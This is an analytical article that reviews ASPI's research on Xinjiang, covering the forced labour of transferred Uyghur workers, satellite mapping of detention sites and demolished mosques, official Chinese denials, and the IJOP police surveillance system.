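# ASPI's Research on Xinjiang: Forced Labour, Detention Sites and Surveillance Technology

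## The Xinjiang crackdown and the 2020 report on Uyghur factory labour

The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people whose homeland is Xinjiang, a region in China's far north-west. Tension between them and the Han, China's ethnic majority, turned deadly in July 2009, when riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, killed 197 people by the official count. After several attacks in 2013 and 2014 that officials blamed on Uyghurs, President Xi Jinping promised a "People's War on Terror". Chen Quanguo, until then the Communist Party's secretary in Tibet, took the same post in Xinjiang on 29 August 2016, according to the timeline in the *Appendix* to the book *Xinjiang Year Zero*. From March 2017 the authorities set up re-education camps, where they held people without trial for political indoctrination. By mid-2018 the camps held hundreds of thousands of people, and some estimates exceed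 a million. Chinese officials call them vocational training centres.

Outsiders can check little of this in Xinjiang itself. When fifteen Western ambassadors asked to meet the region's leaders in November 2018, China refused. Uyghurs abroad who speak out often have relatives within reach of the police. Researchers therefore rely on publicly available sources, including satellite images, government notices, tenders and local news. They can learn more than one might expect, because local officials and factory managers treat moving Uyghurs into jobs as an achievement and publish head counts, photographs and speeches about it.

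The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) is a Canberra think tank founded in 2001 to give the Australian government ideas on defence and strategy. It began mapping the detention camps in Xinjiang in 2018. In early 2020, its report *Uyghurs for sale* (Xu, Cave and colleagues, 2020) estimated that more than 80,000 Uyghurs had gone to work in factories outside Xinjiang between 2017 and 2019, under conditions that "strongly suggest forced labour", and linked those factories to 83 well-known brands.

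### Xinjiang Aid and the price of a worker

Labour transfers, the government programmes that recruit rural people in Xinjiang and assign them to jobs elsewhere, began before the camps. Beijing encouraged them from the early 2000s, and rights groups were already calling them coercive. In June 2009 Han workers at a toy factory in Guangdong attacked their Uyghur colleagues and killed at least two. The Urumqi riots grew out of protests over those deaths, and factory managers across China cut back on Uyghur labour.

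The Chinese government responded in 2010 with Xinjiang Aid, a policy that pairs richer provinces and their companies with parts of Xinjiang. After 2017, the government pressed these partners to find work for newly "re-educated" Uyghurs. Companies can take part by opening satellite factories in Xinjiang or by taking Uyghur workers into their plants elsewhere in China. Xinhua, the state news agency, counted some 4,400 enterprises that had opened satellite factories. ASPI's headline number covers only the workers who left Xinjiang.

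Under a 2018 Xinjiang government notice, an organiser earned 20 yuan (about US$3) for sending one "surplus labourer" to a job elsewhere in Xinjiang for more than nine months, and 300 yuan (about US$43) for sending one outside the region. The receiving factory got 1,000 yuan for each worker it hired for a year and 5,000 yuan for each it hired for three years. The minimum wage in Urumqi was then 1,620 yuan a month, so the factory received less than one month's minimum pay for a one-year contract and about three months' for a three-year contract. Many countries subsidise hiring, so the factory payments prove nothing about coercion. The organiser's fee matters more because it was fifteen times higher for jobs outside Xinjiang, which rewarded officials and brokers for sending people far from home whether or not they wanted to go.

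Brokers also advertised Uyghur workers online. A November 2019 notice on a forum run by the search engine Baidu offered 1,000 Uyghurs aged 16 to 18, with a minimum order of 100, delivery within fifteen days and a Uyghur cook. Factory managers could apply to have Xinjiang police stationed at the plant around the clock. There is no evidence that anyone filled such an order, but the broker evidently expected the terms to appeal to managers.

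### Building the figure of 80,000

Xu and colleagues added up three years of labour transfers out of Xinjiang using figures from three articles in Chinese state media. Only the article for 2017 covers a full year, so they extrapolated the totals for the other two years.

| Year | State media count | Count scaled evenly to 12 months | ASPI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 20,859 (full year) | 20,859 | 20,859 |
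| 2018 | 25,378 (first 11 months) | 27,685 | 28,000 |
| 2019 | 15,459 (first 6 months) | 30,918 | 32,000 |
| Total | 61,696 | 79,462 | 80,859 |

About three quarters of the total thus comes from the Chinese government's own count. The projection for 2018 adds only one month and is hard to dispute. The one for 2019 adds half a year, on the assumption that recruitment runs at a similar pace in both halves, and is about a thousand higher than double the half-year count. Xu and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the half-year count covers people whom the government sent to "Xinjiang Aid" areas in eastern and central China, so they may have been allowing for workers who went elsewhere. Without the extra thousand, the total would be "nearly 80,000" rather than "more than 80,000".

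Official targets provide a partial check on the counts. The target for 2017 was 20,000, and officials claimed to have exceeded it by 4%, which gives 20,800 and fits the count. This is not independent confirmation, because both numbers come from the same article in the *Xinjiang Daily*. For 2019, the report gives a target of 25,000, exceeded by about 25%, which makes 31,250, close to its count of 32,000. But the Xinhua article cited for the 25% is dated 4 March 2019, so it cannot contain the result for 2019. If the target and the overshoot both belong to 2018, that year's total would be nearer 31,000 than 28,000, and the three-year sum would go up.

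The official counts also cover all "rural surplus labourers" from Xinjiang, without separating Uyghurs from other workers. Xu and colleagues state in their first note that they use "Uyghurs" as shorthand that includes Kazakhs, Kyrgyz, Hui and other Muslim minorities. Uyghurs probably make up most of the total, given how many of the documented transfers start in the Uyghur south, but nobody can work out the share from these sources. Officials may also have counted transfers rather than people. The headline of the *Xinjiang Daily* article for 2017 gives 2.75 million transfers of all kinds in *renci*, a Chinese unit for instances, so a person who moves twice counts twice. Someone who went east on a one-year contract in 2017 and again in 2019 could therefore appear twice in the 80,000.

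ASPI called its estimate conservative and thought the real number "far higher", because local media do not report every transfer. That is a good reason to think its map of individual transfers is incomplete, but a weaker reason to doubt totals published by the regional government. The researchers also noted that since 2017 officials had often combined different kinds of transfer to meet bigger targets, which may have inflated the totals. "About 80,000 transfers" is a fair reading of the evidence, and a small part of the whole programme. The 20,859 people who left Xinjiang in 2017 were less than 1% of that year's 2.75 million transfers, most of which were within the region.

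The report also counted Baidu search results for phrases about labour transfers to show that the programme was growing. It found a steady rise from 2014, which it described as "the year hardline CCP Secretary Chen Quanguo arrived in Xinjiang". Chen actually arrived in August 2016, and ASPI repeated the mistake in its summary of the findings, The Strategist's *Uyghurs for sale*. No transfer figure depends on the date, but the early part of the rise took place under Chen's predecessor, so Chen cannot have caused it.

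### Three factories

The best documented of the three case studies is Qingdao Taekwang Shoes, a South Korean-owned factory in the eastern province of Shandong that makes more than seven million pairs a year for Nike. In January 2020 it employed about 600 workers from Xinjiang, mostly Uyghur women from the southern prefectures of Hotan and Kashgar. Local officials said 9,800 Uyghurs had come to the plant in more than 60 batches since 2007, so the arrangement began a decade before the camps. The political control of the workers appears to be newer. In June 2019 the local United Front Work Department, a Communist Party office, opened a night school at the plant, where the women study Mandarin, sing the national anthem and receive "patriotic education". Officials inside factories like Taekwang report daily on the workers' "thoughts".

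ASPI also drew on reporting by the *Washington Post*, which had visited the plant. The *Post* reported that the Xinjiang government had sent the women, that they had not chosen to come and that they could not go home for holidays. Its photographs showed watchtowers, razor wire and barbed-wire fences that faced inwards. The women could walk in the nearby streets, past a police post with facial recognition cameras. However, a Hotan news outlet published a letter in January 2018 in which 130 Taekwang workers thanked the government for jobs that paid 2,850 yuan a month. ASPI could not verify the wage or the letter, which was in Mandarin. According to the *Post*, the plant's Uyghur workers hardly speak the language.

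The claim that some workers came straight from the camps rests mainly on the case of Haoyuanpeng, a clothing company in Anhui province. In February 2018 it took 63 workers from Xinjiang and planned to take 500 in all. A government report described the 63 as graduates of the Jiashi County Secondary Vocational School, which ASPI judged had operated as a camp since 2017. Satellite images showed seven new dormitory-style buildings and five prefabricated factory sheds. They also showed a tall fence and brick walls around the compound, a police station at the gate and eleven further checkpoints. Enrolment rose from 500 in 2013 to more than 7,000 in 2019, and in August 2018 the school advertised for staff to run "military-style management".

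That is a strong case that the place had become something other than a school, but it is less strong for the 63 workers in particular. The job advertisement and the later enrolment figure both postdate their departure, so the main evidence from the relevant time is the satellite image of January 2018, and the findings do not rule out that ordinary pupils still studied there. Xu and colleagues wrote that "some" of the 80,000 came directly from camps, but the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists wrote "many" in its account of the report, *Uighurs Sent From Camps to Factories, New Report Says*.

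*Uyghurs for Sale* links Apple to Uyghur labour through O-Film, an electronics company. Between 28 April and 1 May 2017, Lop county in Hotan sent 700 Uyghurs to O-Film's factory in Nanchang, Jiangxi province. A local newspaper wrote that they should "gradually alter their ideology" and feel gratitude toward the Party, and the county sent "politically reliable" minders with them. That October the Hotan government offered O-Film another 1,300 people, and in December a Uyghur who claimed to have worked at the plant said it had more than a thousand Uyghur workers.

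O-Film made the front cameras for the iPhone 8 and iPhone X, and Apple named it on its public supplier list. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, visited a different O-Film factory, in Guangzhou, that same December and praised the company's "humane approach towards employees", according to a press release that O-Film later deleted. The link between the two companies is certain, but ASPI has no document showing that the Uyghurs in Nanchang worked on Apple's parts. The evidence on their treatment is also thinner than for Taekwang, because it consists largely of what officials and their newspapers chose to print.

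### From 27 factories to 83 brands

ASPI identified 27 factories in nine provinces that had taken workers from Xinjiang since 2017, then looked up whom each one supplied. The chain that runs through Highbroad, a maker of display parts in Hefei, shows how this worked:

1. Guma county in Hotan sent more than 500 Uyghurs to Highbroad in late 2017 and 544 to a subsidiary in 2018, according to official sources and state media.
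2. Highbroad earned 79.19% of its operating revenue from BOE, a Beijing company that is among the world's largest screen makers. This comes from Highbroad's annual report for 2018.
3. BOE was on Apple's published list of suppliers.

Each step is documented, and for the second and third, the company concerned had good reason to get the facts right. But BOE sells screens to many customers, and no source shows that a Highbroad part ended up in an Apple product. Xu and colleagues point to BOE's growing business in OLED screens for Apple, but their appendix lists Highbroad's products as backlight modules and LCD components, and an OLED screen needs no backlight.

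The evidence for some other brands is weaker. BMW, Jaguar, Land Rover, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen are among the 83 because Highbroad's hiring advertisements and a Chinese industry directory named them as end customers. A company seeking recruits has good reason to mention well-known customers. Haoyuanpeng advertised a partnership with Adidas and put up a large Adidas billboard at its Xinjiang factory, but Adidas told ASPI that it had no active relationship with the firm. For Taekwang, by contrast, the researchers could cite Nike's own published factory data. Readers need to check the appendix to see who made each claim and judge how firmly a brand belongs on the list.

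The appendix also shows how so few factories are linked to so many brands. ASPI found no supply chain information for eleven of the factories, so about fifteen account for all the brands. O-Film alone listed 24 "strategic partners" on its website, and all 24 are among the 83 brands. Some entries overlap. The list counts Roewe, MG and SAIC Motor separately, although SAIC owns Roewe and sells Roewe's cars abroad as MGs.

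The number of companies named in the report varies. The executive summary lists 83. A second list further on adds Marks & Spencer, which makes 84, but the text around it still gives 83. Later versions of the report give 82, for reasons that remain unclear. "More than 80", the wording in The Strategist, is safer.

ASPI could tie fewer than 10,000 of the 80,000 transferred Uyghurs to named factories, even counting whole batches when only part of a batch went to the factory in question. It did not know where the other 70,000 went or whom they worked for. The two headline numbers therefore should not be combined to suggest that 80,000 Uyghurs worked for 83 brands.

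### Does the evidence amount to forced labour?

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, defines forced labour in a 1930 convention as work that a person is made to do under threat of a penalty and has not offered to do voluntarily. The ILO lists 11 indicators to help inspectors recognise it. Xu and colleagues argued that six may apply to the transferred workers: threats, abuse of a vulnerable position, restricted movement, isolation, abusive conditions and excessive hours. They did not make a case for the other five, which are deception, physical and sexual violence, confiscated identity papers, withheld wages and debt bondage.

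The evidence for isolation is solid. Official notices and press reports describe segregated trains and dormitories, and one government minder for every 50 workers. Restricted movement is well supported at Taekwang, though even there the women could leave the compound. The researchers based their finding of excessive hours mostly on evening classes in Mandarin and politics, although that indicator is meant for overtime. They also wrote that some factories paid Uyghurs less than Han colleagues, but the study they cite for this concerns factories inside Xinjiang. Electronic tracking of the workers is also part of their argument.

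The case for calling the work forced labour depends mostly on the threat of a penalty, and there is little direct testimony about that. *Bitter Winter*, a magazine on religious freedom in China, quoted an unnamed person who said that transferred workers in Fujian province were all former detainees and faced renewed detention if they refused. Other Uyghurs who got out of China described a constant fear of being sent back to a camp. None of these accounts comes from the three case-study factories. The rest of the case is inferred from conditions in Xinjiang, where the police had locked up hundreds of thousands of people without trial, so officials offering jobs hardly needed to state the consequences of refusing.

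China rejects all of these allegations. Its officials describe the transfers as voluntary poverty relief, and in March 2019 the Xinjiang government's press office told Agence France-Presse that "no enterprise obtains labour from training centres". China's position has not changed since. In June 2026 the state newspaper *China Daily* published another denial, *Forced labor allegations in Xinjiang denied* (2026). In August the Commerce Ministry called the region stable, prosperous and free of forced labour, according to CNA's *China's Commerce Ministry denies US accusation of forced labour in Xinjiang* (2026).

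The reply has some merit, since many families in southern Xinjiang are poor and some people will have wanted a factory wage. But the government's own papers contradict the claim that training and job placement are separate. Karakax county wrote in its work report for 2019 that it would find jobs for each batch of trainees and then transfer them. Makit county went further in early 2017, when it signed contracts with five factories for 500 workers before a three-month programme of detention and indoctrination had begun. It did this to guarantee a "100% employment rate", which left no room for trainees who would rather stay at home.

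Xu and colleagues wrote that they were "unable to confirm that all employment transfers from Xinjiang are forced", and they confined their finding of coercion to the cases with enough detail to judge. People who cited the report's headline number rarely mentioned this qualification.

### What later evidence added

The programme outlasted the period that ASPI studied. By May 2020, with the first wave of COVID-19 under control in China, the government had reportedly resumed job placements for tens of thousands of Uyghurs from the camps, and many provinces had quotas for taking in workers. In September 2020, China's State Council published a white paper defending its policy, which gave the largest figures yet. It stated that Xinjiang had relocated an average of more than 2.76 million surplus rural workers a year between 2014 and 2019, over 60% of them from the south. According to the *Appendix*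 to *Xinjiang Year Zero*, some researchers read these figures as a tacit admission. They are official confirmation of the programme's scale, but they do not show how many people went unwillingly.

Attention has since moved from the camps to the labour transfers. The workers ASPI traced to eastern China were part of a system that operates mostly within Xinjiang, and Turkistan Times' *If the Government Tells You to Go, You Have to Go* says that labour in prisons and camps makes up only a small portion of the forced labour there. In its *Call to Action*, the Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region notes that the authorities appear to have released some detainees and may have closed some smaller camps, while state labour programmes continue in changed form.

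Legal assessments have also become more severe. In August 2022 Tomoya Obokata, the UN's Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of slavery, concluded that forced labour was occurring in Xinjiang and that some instances might amount to enslavement as a crime against humanity, which he thought merited further independent analysis. Anti-Slavery International, a London charity, commissioned that analysis in 2025 and published it in November 2026 as *State-Imposed Forced Labour and Crimes Against Humanity in the Uyghur Region* (2026). According to Webindia123's *Chinas state-imposed forced labour against Uyghurs constitutes enslavement, finds new report* (2026), the report concluded that labour in the camps, which peaked between 2017 and 2019, was enslavement because the authorities exercised powers of ownership over the detainees. It also found that labour transfers, now the main form of state-imposed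 forced labour, take place under threat of detention and have amounted to enslavement "in many instances". This is a graver charge than ASPI made in 2020, though like ASPI's it does not cover every worker.

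## Mapping detention sites and mosques from satellite images

ASPI's labour researchers had used satellite images to assess single compounds, such as the "school" that supplied Haoyuanpeng's workers. Nathan Ruser, another ASPI researcher, and several colleagues spent two years doing the same for all of Xinjiang. In September 2020 they launched the Xinjiang Data Project, a website with an interactive map of more than 380 suspected detention sites and hundreds of mosques and shrines. Ruser's report *Documenting Xinjiang's detention system* describes the detention sites, and a second report covers the mosques.

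### From new lights to a list of sites

Xinjiang is nearly four times the size of California, too large to search building by building. Ruser began by comparing satellite measurements of light at night from early 2017, just before most of the camps went up, with those from later years, according to The China Project's *380 detention camps identified in Xinjiang, showing continued mass incarceration* (2020). The researchers then looked more closely at places that had been dark and were now lit. Some were highway checkpoints, and others were large public compounds such as schools. In daytime images, the researchers could pick out the detention sites by their high walls, watchtowers and barbed wire.

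Lower-security sites are harder to recognise because many used to be schools or hospitals and still look like them. VOA's *China Falsely Attacks Aussie Think Tank Documenting Uyghur Persecution* lists the signs that ASPI used to identify these sites: fences around individual buildings, wire "tunnels" that restrict movement, and a lack of cars and people. The researchers also used construction tenders, witness accounts, press reports and other people's lists of camps. These sources matter most for converted buildings in towns, where a new use may add little light. ASPI counted only sites that the authorities had built or greatly expanded since 2017, so its map leaves out older prisons that were not greatly expanded in that period.

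A month earlier, BuzzFeed News had published its own list, based on the blank grey tiles that Baidu's online maps showed over known camps at a certain zoom level. Killing recounts in *Interrogating China's "Google Maps" to Investigate the Xinjiang Detention Centers* that the team found about five million such tiles, narrowed them down to some 50,000 near towns and main roads, and compared those places with satellite images. They identified 268 compounds.

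ASPI's total is about 40% higher than BuzzFeed's, and Hong Kong Free Press' *China running 380 detention centres in Xinjiang* (2020) described the network as "much bigger than previously thought". Part of the gap may come from counting rules, since many of BuzzFeed's compounds contain two or three camps and prisons. In *Explaining Variation in the Growth and Decline of Detention Facilities across Xinjiang*, written for the US research organisation RAND, Robinson and Mann (2021) calculated that about half of ASPI's sites lie within a kilometre of another one, often inside the same compound.

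### Four tiers of security

Ruser sorted the sites into four tiers by the security visible in satellite images. The features below come from the summary in the Daily Times article *China expands network of detention centers in Xinjiang, ASPI reports*. The counts come from *Investigating the Growth of Detention Facilities in Xinjiang Using Nighttime Lighting* (2021) by Robinson and Mann, who disagreed with ASPI about the purpose of the two upper tiers.

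| Tier | Sites | Visible features | ASPI's label | RAND's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | Converted schools and hospitals with added fencing, often linked to factories | Lower-security re-education camp | Same |
| 2 | 94 | Perimeter wall, watchtowers and barbed wire, but also classrooms and open space | Dedicated re-education camp | Same |
| 3 | 72 | Guarded gate, fenced entrance tunnels, up to six layers of wire, separate offices | Detention centre | Long-term prison |
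| 4 | 107 | High walls, dozens of cell blocks, no apparent exercise yards | Maximum-security prison | Pre-trial or administrative detention centre |

The counts add up to 381, although Robinson and Mann analysed 380 sites.

RAND bases its argument on what inmates need. The tier 3 sites have recreation areas and offices next to secure housing, in line with China's published construction rules for prisons. The tier 4 sites are fortified cell blocks, mostly without recreation areas, offices or factories, which suits short stays. Ruser thought those 107 sites held convicts, while RAND thinks they held mainly people whom no court had sentenced. Ruser had acknowledged that such a mistake was possible and warned that the tiers might not match any official classification, according to Radio Free Asia's *Study Finds 380 Camps in Xinjiang's Still Expanding Internment Program*.

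Later evidence supports RAND. Pre-trial centres all over China follow the same construction standards, which makes them easy to recognise from above. Xinjiang Victims Database's *A review of pre-trial detention centers in Xinjiang*, published in 2025, lists 199 of them, about a third of which are retired, leaving roughly 130 in use. ASPI's count of 107 is somewhat lower, which would make sense if ASPI left out older jails that had not grown. The cells in these centres also have their own small open-air yards, which may be why Ruser saw no exercise yards. Xinjiang Victims Database's *Pre-trial detention center series* notes that between 2017 and 2019 the police also used these jails to hold people on their way to the camps, so not everyone inside was awaiting trial.

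### Construction after the "graduation"

In July 2019 Shohrat Zakir, the chairman of the Xinjiang government, told reporters that more than 90% of the people in the "vocational training centres" had graduated and found jobs, and in December he said all of them had. ASPI found at least 61 sites with new construction or expansion between July 2019 and July 2020, and builders were still working on at least 14 of them in 2020. The Strategist's *Uncovering China's Muslim gulag* (2020), ASPI's own account of the launch, describes a camp in Kashgar, completed in January 2020, with 13 five-storey residential buildings behind a 14-metre wall. Workers also added a kilometre of new buildings in 2019 to the camp at Dabancheng, near Urumqi, which was already the region's largest.

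Ruser wrote that this evidence contradicted the officials. It certainly contradicts their implication that mass detention was over, but it is weaker evidence against their literal claim, which concerned only the training centres. About half of the expanded sites were in the two higher-security tiers, while about 70 lower-security camps had lost fences, walls or watchtowers and eight appeared to have closed. Amnesty International's *The debate around the evolution of the internment camp system* partly corroborates this, finding that the converted buildings it examined had lost their security features by 2020 and had probably stopped operating as camps.

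Many detainees may have been moved from camps to jails and prisons. According to the Victims Database, Dabancheng became a pre-trial centre in 2019, and prosecutors in Xinjiang indicted 96,596 people that year. The roughly thirty re-education camps that also expanded are harder to reconcile with Zakir's statement.

### What the night lights add

Robinson and Mann followed the light over ASPI's sites month by month. RAND did this work with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US government's satellite-imagery agency, according to RAND's *China's Disappeared Uyghurs*. The method had four steps:

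1. They took monthly cloud-free images from a US satellite sensor for January 2014 to May 2020.
2. They resampled the images from pixels about 350 metres wide to 30 metres, then averaged the light within 200 metres, 500 metres or one kilometre of each site. An algorithm chose the circle, to keep out light from neighbouring buildings.
3. They expressed each month's light relative to the same site's level in January 2018, so that they could compare large and small sites.
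4. They smoothed the results with a ten-month moving average, applied twice, and counted as growth any period of at least six months in which the smoothed line kept rising.

Between 2016 and early 2019, 69% of the sites began a major period of growth. These periods lasted 27 months on average and left light levels 370% higher. The number of sites getting brighter rose from 75 in January 2016 to 274 by December 2017.

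Robinson and Mann's study is a less independent test of ASPI's map than it appears, because it used ASPI's locations, many of which ASPI had found by looking for new lights. ASPI had also listed only sites that were new or expanded, so most were bound to get brighter. The study mainly adds approximate dates for the growth. The number of growing sites starts to climb in early 2016, before Chen Quanguo became Xinjiang's Party secretary in August, but the smoothing tends to date growth too early, by a few months at one site in Turpan. The light data therefore can't show whether the building boom began under Chen.

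In a companion study, *Have Any of Xinjiang's Detention Facilities Closed?*, Robinson and Mann (2021) looked for sites that had gone dark. At 329 of the 380 sites (87%), night-time light had stayed stable, kept growing or fallen only partway to its level before construction. At the other 51, it had fallen to roughly that level. The researchers examined nearly 400 daytime images of these 51 sites and found likely closures at only 11, based on signs such as demolition, empty car parks and uncleared snow.

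These results give a minimum number of closures, because Robinson and Mann kept ASPI's judgment that a site was in use when the images were inconclusive, and because a camp that had become an ordinary school would also have kept its lights on. Their comparisons between types of site depend less on such assumptions. Long-term prisons were more likely than other sites to still be growing in 2019 and 2020, and camps that had lost their fences or towers were much more likely to dim. Both findings fit a move from camps to prisons.

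### The official rebuttal and a "nursing home" in Makit

The Xinjiang government first disputed individual sites. On 27 November 2020 it presented photographs and videos of four places on ASPI's map that it identified as schools, a logistics park and a home for the elderly. The state-run tabloid Global Times published the material in *Xinjiang offers real-site photos to debunk satellite images 'evidence' of 'detention centers'* (2020). A regional spokesman, Ilijan Anayt, called the use of satellite images "absurd" (Cui and Mao, *Use of Xinjiang satellite images 'misleading'*, 2020). Ruser described the rebuttal as "straight-up lies" (Lew, *Australian researcher hits back at Chinese tabloid over Xinjiang report*).

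The claim about the home for the elderly can be checked because the Global Times printed the building's coordinates, 38.8367° north, 77.7056° east, in Makit county. The Victims Database places the county's current pre-trial centre, in use since 2017 or 2018, at 38.83655° north, 77.70617° east. The two points are about 50 metres apart, close enough to be in the same compound. The database cites documents to support its identification of the site, and places the older jail that the centre replaced almost ten kilometres away.

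The evidence here favours ASPI. There may well be a nursing home in the area, but a photograph of one does not show what stands at those coordinates.

On 9 April 2021, Xu Guixiang, another regional government spokesman, told a press conference in Beijing that 343 of the 380 sites were schools, government buildings, hospitals, homes or shops. Mai noted in *Xinjiang 'internment camps'* that Xu did not say what the other 37 were.

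Both sides could be right about some sites, since ASPI itself describes the lowest tier as converted schools and hospitals. But this cannot explain all of Xu's figure. Even if all 202 re-education camps were civilian buildings, about 140 of the 179 sites in the two upper tiers would have to be civilian too. The 37 remaining sites are also too few to include all the jails, since the Victims Database's tables list more than 40 pre-trial centres that first appear between 2017 and 2020, not counting camps or prisons. Xu's figure could be correct if "government buildings" included police jails, but then it would not contradict ASPI.

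By the time of VOA's report on Xu's claim, ASPI had corrected its map, adding 11 sites and removing six, which left 385. Four of the six were duplicates, and ASPI no longer believed the other two were working as detention centres. The US State Department's *2021 Report on International Religious Freedom* uses the corrected total. The small number of removals is reassuring, but ASPI made them itself, and journalists have been able to visit only a few of the camps.

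### Estimating how many mosques are gone

In *Cultural erasure*, Ruser, Leibold and colleagues (2020) checked satellite images from 2019 and 2020 for a sample of 533 mosques that stood before the 2017 crackdown. They found that 170 had disappeared and 175 were damaged, often missing a dome or minarets. The other 188 looked unchanged. From this sample they estimated that about 8,450 mosques across the region had disappeared, mostly since 2017, and that another 7,550 were damaged.

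The sample needed correcting because it included too many mosques from Urumqi. The capital has 1.4% of Xinjiang's mosques but accounted for 129 of the 533 in the sample, or 24%. Only 17% of those had disappeared, compared with 36.6% of the 404 elsewhere. The table shows the effect of the correction, based on the official 2004 count of roughly 23,700 mosques.

| Method | Share destroyed | Mosques destroyed |
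|---|---|---|
| Raw sample | 31.9% | about 7,600 |
| Urumqi reduced to its true share | 36.4% | about 8,600 |
| ASPI's weighting by prefecture | 35.7% | 8,450 |

ASPI's version works by prefecture, the tier of government below the region. Where the sample covered more than 2.5% of a prefecture's mosques, Ruser and colleagues applied that prefecture's rate of destruction. In other prefectures, they averaged the local rate with the rate for Xinjiang outside Urumqi, so that a handful of local mosques could not skew the result.

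ASPI gives a margin of error of ±4% at 95% confidence for its estimate of 8,450 destroyed mosques. For a simple random sample, the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share destroyed and n is the sample size. With p = 0.319 and n = 533, this is four percentage points. The stated margin therefore seems to be 4% of all mosques, about 950 buildings, rather than 4% of the 8,450, which would be about 340. The true margin is probably wider, because almost all of Xinjiang's mosques are outside Urumqi but only 404 of the sampled mosques are. Using 404 as the sample size gives a margin of 4.7 points, or a range of about 7,350 to 9,550 destroyed mosques.

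The formula also assumes that every mosque had an equal chance of selection. Almost two thirds of the sample came from online map databases, which are likely to favour prominent buildings. The researchers found the rest by searching circles around a county centre, a township and a village in each county, spending about five minutes on each circle. Domed mosques are easier to spot from above than plain prayer halls. The vast majority of the undamaged mosques had no visible Islamic features to remove, so the sample may overstate the damage.

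Ruser and colleagues built their list of mosques from images taken before 2017, so that a building's later disappearance would not influence whether they identified it as a mosque. They also found no significant link between damage and either population density or distance from the county centre.

The 2004 baseline is another source of error. If local officials had already closed some of those mosques before 2017, the method still assigns them a share of the later destruction. The baseline could also make the estimate too low, since official statistics show some 600 new mosques since 2004, which would add about 200 to the estimate. The method does not detect closures that leave the building standing. Visitors to the region told ASPI that roughly three quarters of the mosques still standing were padlocked or had other uses, though this was their impression and not a survey result.

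Ordinary redevelopment is unlikely to account for most of the losses, because most of the sites where mosques were demolished remain vacant. The researchers found no damage to the 22 churches and temples they checked, but they caution that this sample is too small for firm conclusions. They also examined 382 shrines, cemeteries and other sacred sites, and found that 30% were gone and 28% were damaged. They did not extend those rates to the whole region because nobody knows how many such sites there were.

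Local authorities have said the "mosque rectification" campaign, which began in 2016, was meant to improve safety and public services. Some old buildings may have been unsafe. Chinese officials also reply that the state protects religious freedom, and they cite more than 24,000 mosques in Xinjiang as proof. But the official total is nearly the same as in 2004, and it doesn't show whether a particular mosque is still there. A current list with addresses could settle much of the dispute.

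### The jails in 2025

The Victims Database's review is more recent but covers only pre-trial centres. Its researchers counted cells in satellite images and applied official standards, which allow eight people in a cell 4.2 metres wide and sixteen in one 6 metres wide. They estimated that capacity began to rise steeply around 2014, grew fivefold within ten years and levelled off in about 2021 at roughly 100,000 places. Under the standards, a replacement jail is expected to be about 20% larger than the old one, so a fivefold increase would normally take nearly nine rounds of replacement (1.2 to the power of 8.8 is about 5).

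The largest centres, in Yarkand county and at Dabancheng, have room for about 10,000 people each. A few more centres have appeared since 2021, including a large one in Tumshuq in 2022 or 2023, while several older jails have closed. Police records and testimony suggest that jails commonly held four times their capacity at the height of the crackdown, which would mean they held hundreds of thousands of people at once between 2017 and 2019. New detentions have since fallen, and the researchers treat 100,000 as a likely upper limit for the number of people now in pre-trial detention. The images cannot show how many places in the centres are occupied.

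## What ASPI documented about surveillance technology

ASPI has written about how the police chose people for the camps and jails, and how officials kept track of the workers they sent to distant factories, which satellite images don't show. Its own research mostly traces the companies and government offices involved. Much of the best evidence on the police systems comes from Human Rights Watch, journalists and leaked documents.

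### Tracking transferred workers

*Uyghurs for sale* describes a central database of transferred workers that Xinjiang's human resources department developed. A team of 100 specialists in Xinjiang maintained the database, which recorded each worker's medical, ideological and employment details. It took information from social welfare cards, a group on the messaging service WeChat, and a smartphone app that tracked each worker's movements and activities.

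Xu and colleagues attribute this to a provincial government document, but their notes cite a May 2017 Xinhua article about job transfers from one prefecture, Hotan. They could not identify the app and thought the official wording was deliberately vague. The article is good evidence that officials meant to track workers electronically and had the staff to do it. It is unknown how many of the 80,000 transferred workers had the app.

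People, including the government minders, did much of the monitoring in the factories. A Uyghur sent to Fujian told *Bitter Winter* that police regularly searched the dormitories and checked phones for religious content, and that anyone caught with a Quran would go back to a camp for three to five years. The *Washington Post* discovered the facial recognition cameras at Taekwang's side gate, and ASPI cited its finding.

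Xu and colleagues urged campaigners to treat constant monitoring of workers and their digital communications, in and outside working hours, as a new indicator of forced labour. The ILO's list of indicators has no such item, so ASPI had to place digital surveillance under intimidation and restricted movement. A separate indicator could help inspectors, who look for locked gates and confiscated passports and could easily miss a worker who walks out freely but is tracked by phone. But warehouses and delivery firms in many countries also track their staff. Tracking points to forced labour when the people doing it can also punish a worker for leaving, as the police in Xinjiang could.

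### How the police system flags a person

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is the Xinjiang police system that combines data on residents and flags people for investigation. A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, supplies it. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) is the most detailed account of how IJOP works. The organisation obtained a November 2017 version of the phone app that officials use to communicate with IJOP and hired the Berlin security company Cure53 to reverse engineer it. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so they could see the app's instructions to officials but not how the central system processed the answers.

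IJOP collects data from machines and officials. Cameras, checkpoints and devices that pick up phones' wireless signals record where people go. In July 2016 petrol stations began requiring drivers to swipe their identity cards. The system also monitors electricity use and appears to draw on records of parcel deliveries. Officials add what they learn on home visits, in the street or in the camps, including a person's blood type, exact height, religious status and activities abroad. The system links all this data to each person's national identity number.

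Many of the flags follow simple if-then rules. IJOP prompts an official to investigate if the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, a phone or identity card can no longer be tracked, a household uses an unusual amount of electricity, or someone stays abroad too long. Sometimes a relative's new phone number is enough. The app also lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and marks 36 types of people for special attention. One type is people who avoid their neighbours and seldom use the front door, which an official or informer would have to notice.

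When a person is flagged, the app sends an official an "investigative mission" with a form. For high electricity use, the form lists explanations such as new appliances, renovation or farm work, and the official decides whether the police should investigate further. At checkpoints, the instructions are to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or make an immediate arrest. Alim, a former detainee, told Human Rights Watch about setting off an alarm at a shopping mall entrance after a week of moving around freely. The police said they updated the list every day and advised Alim to avoid public places.

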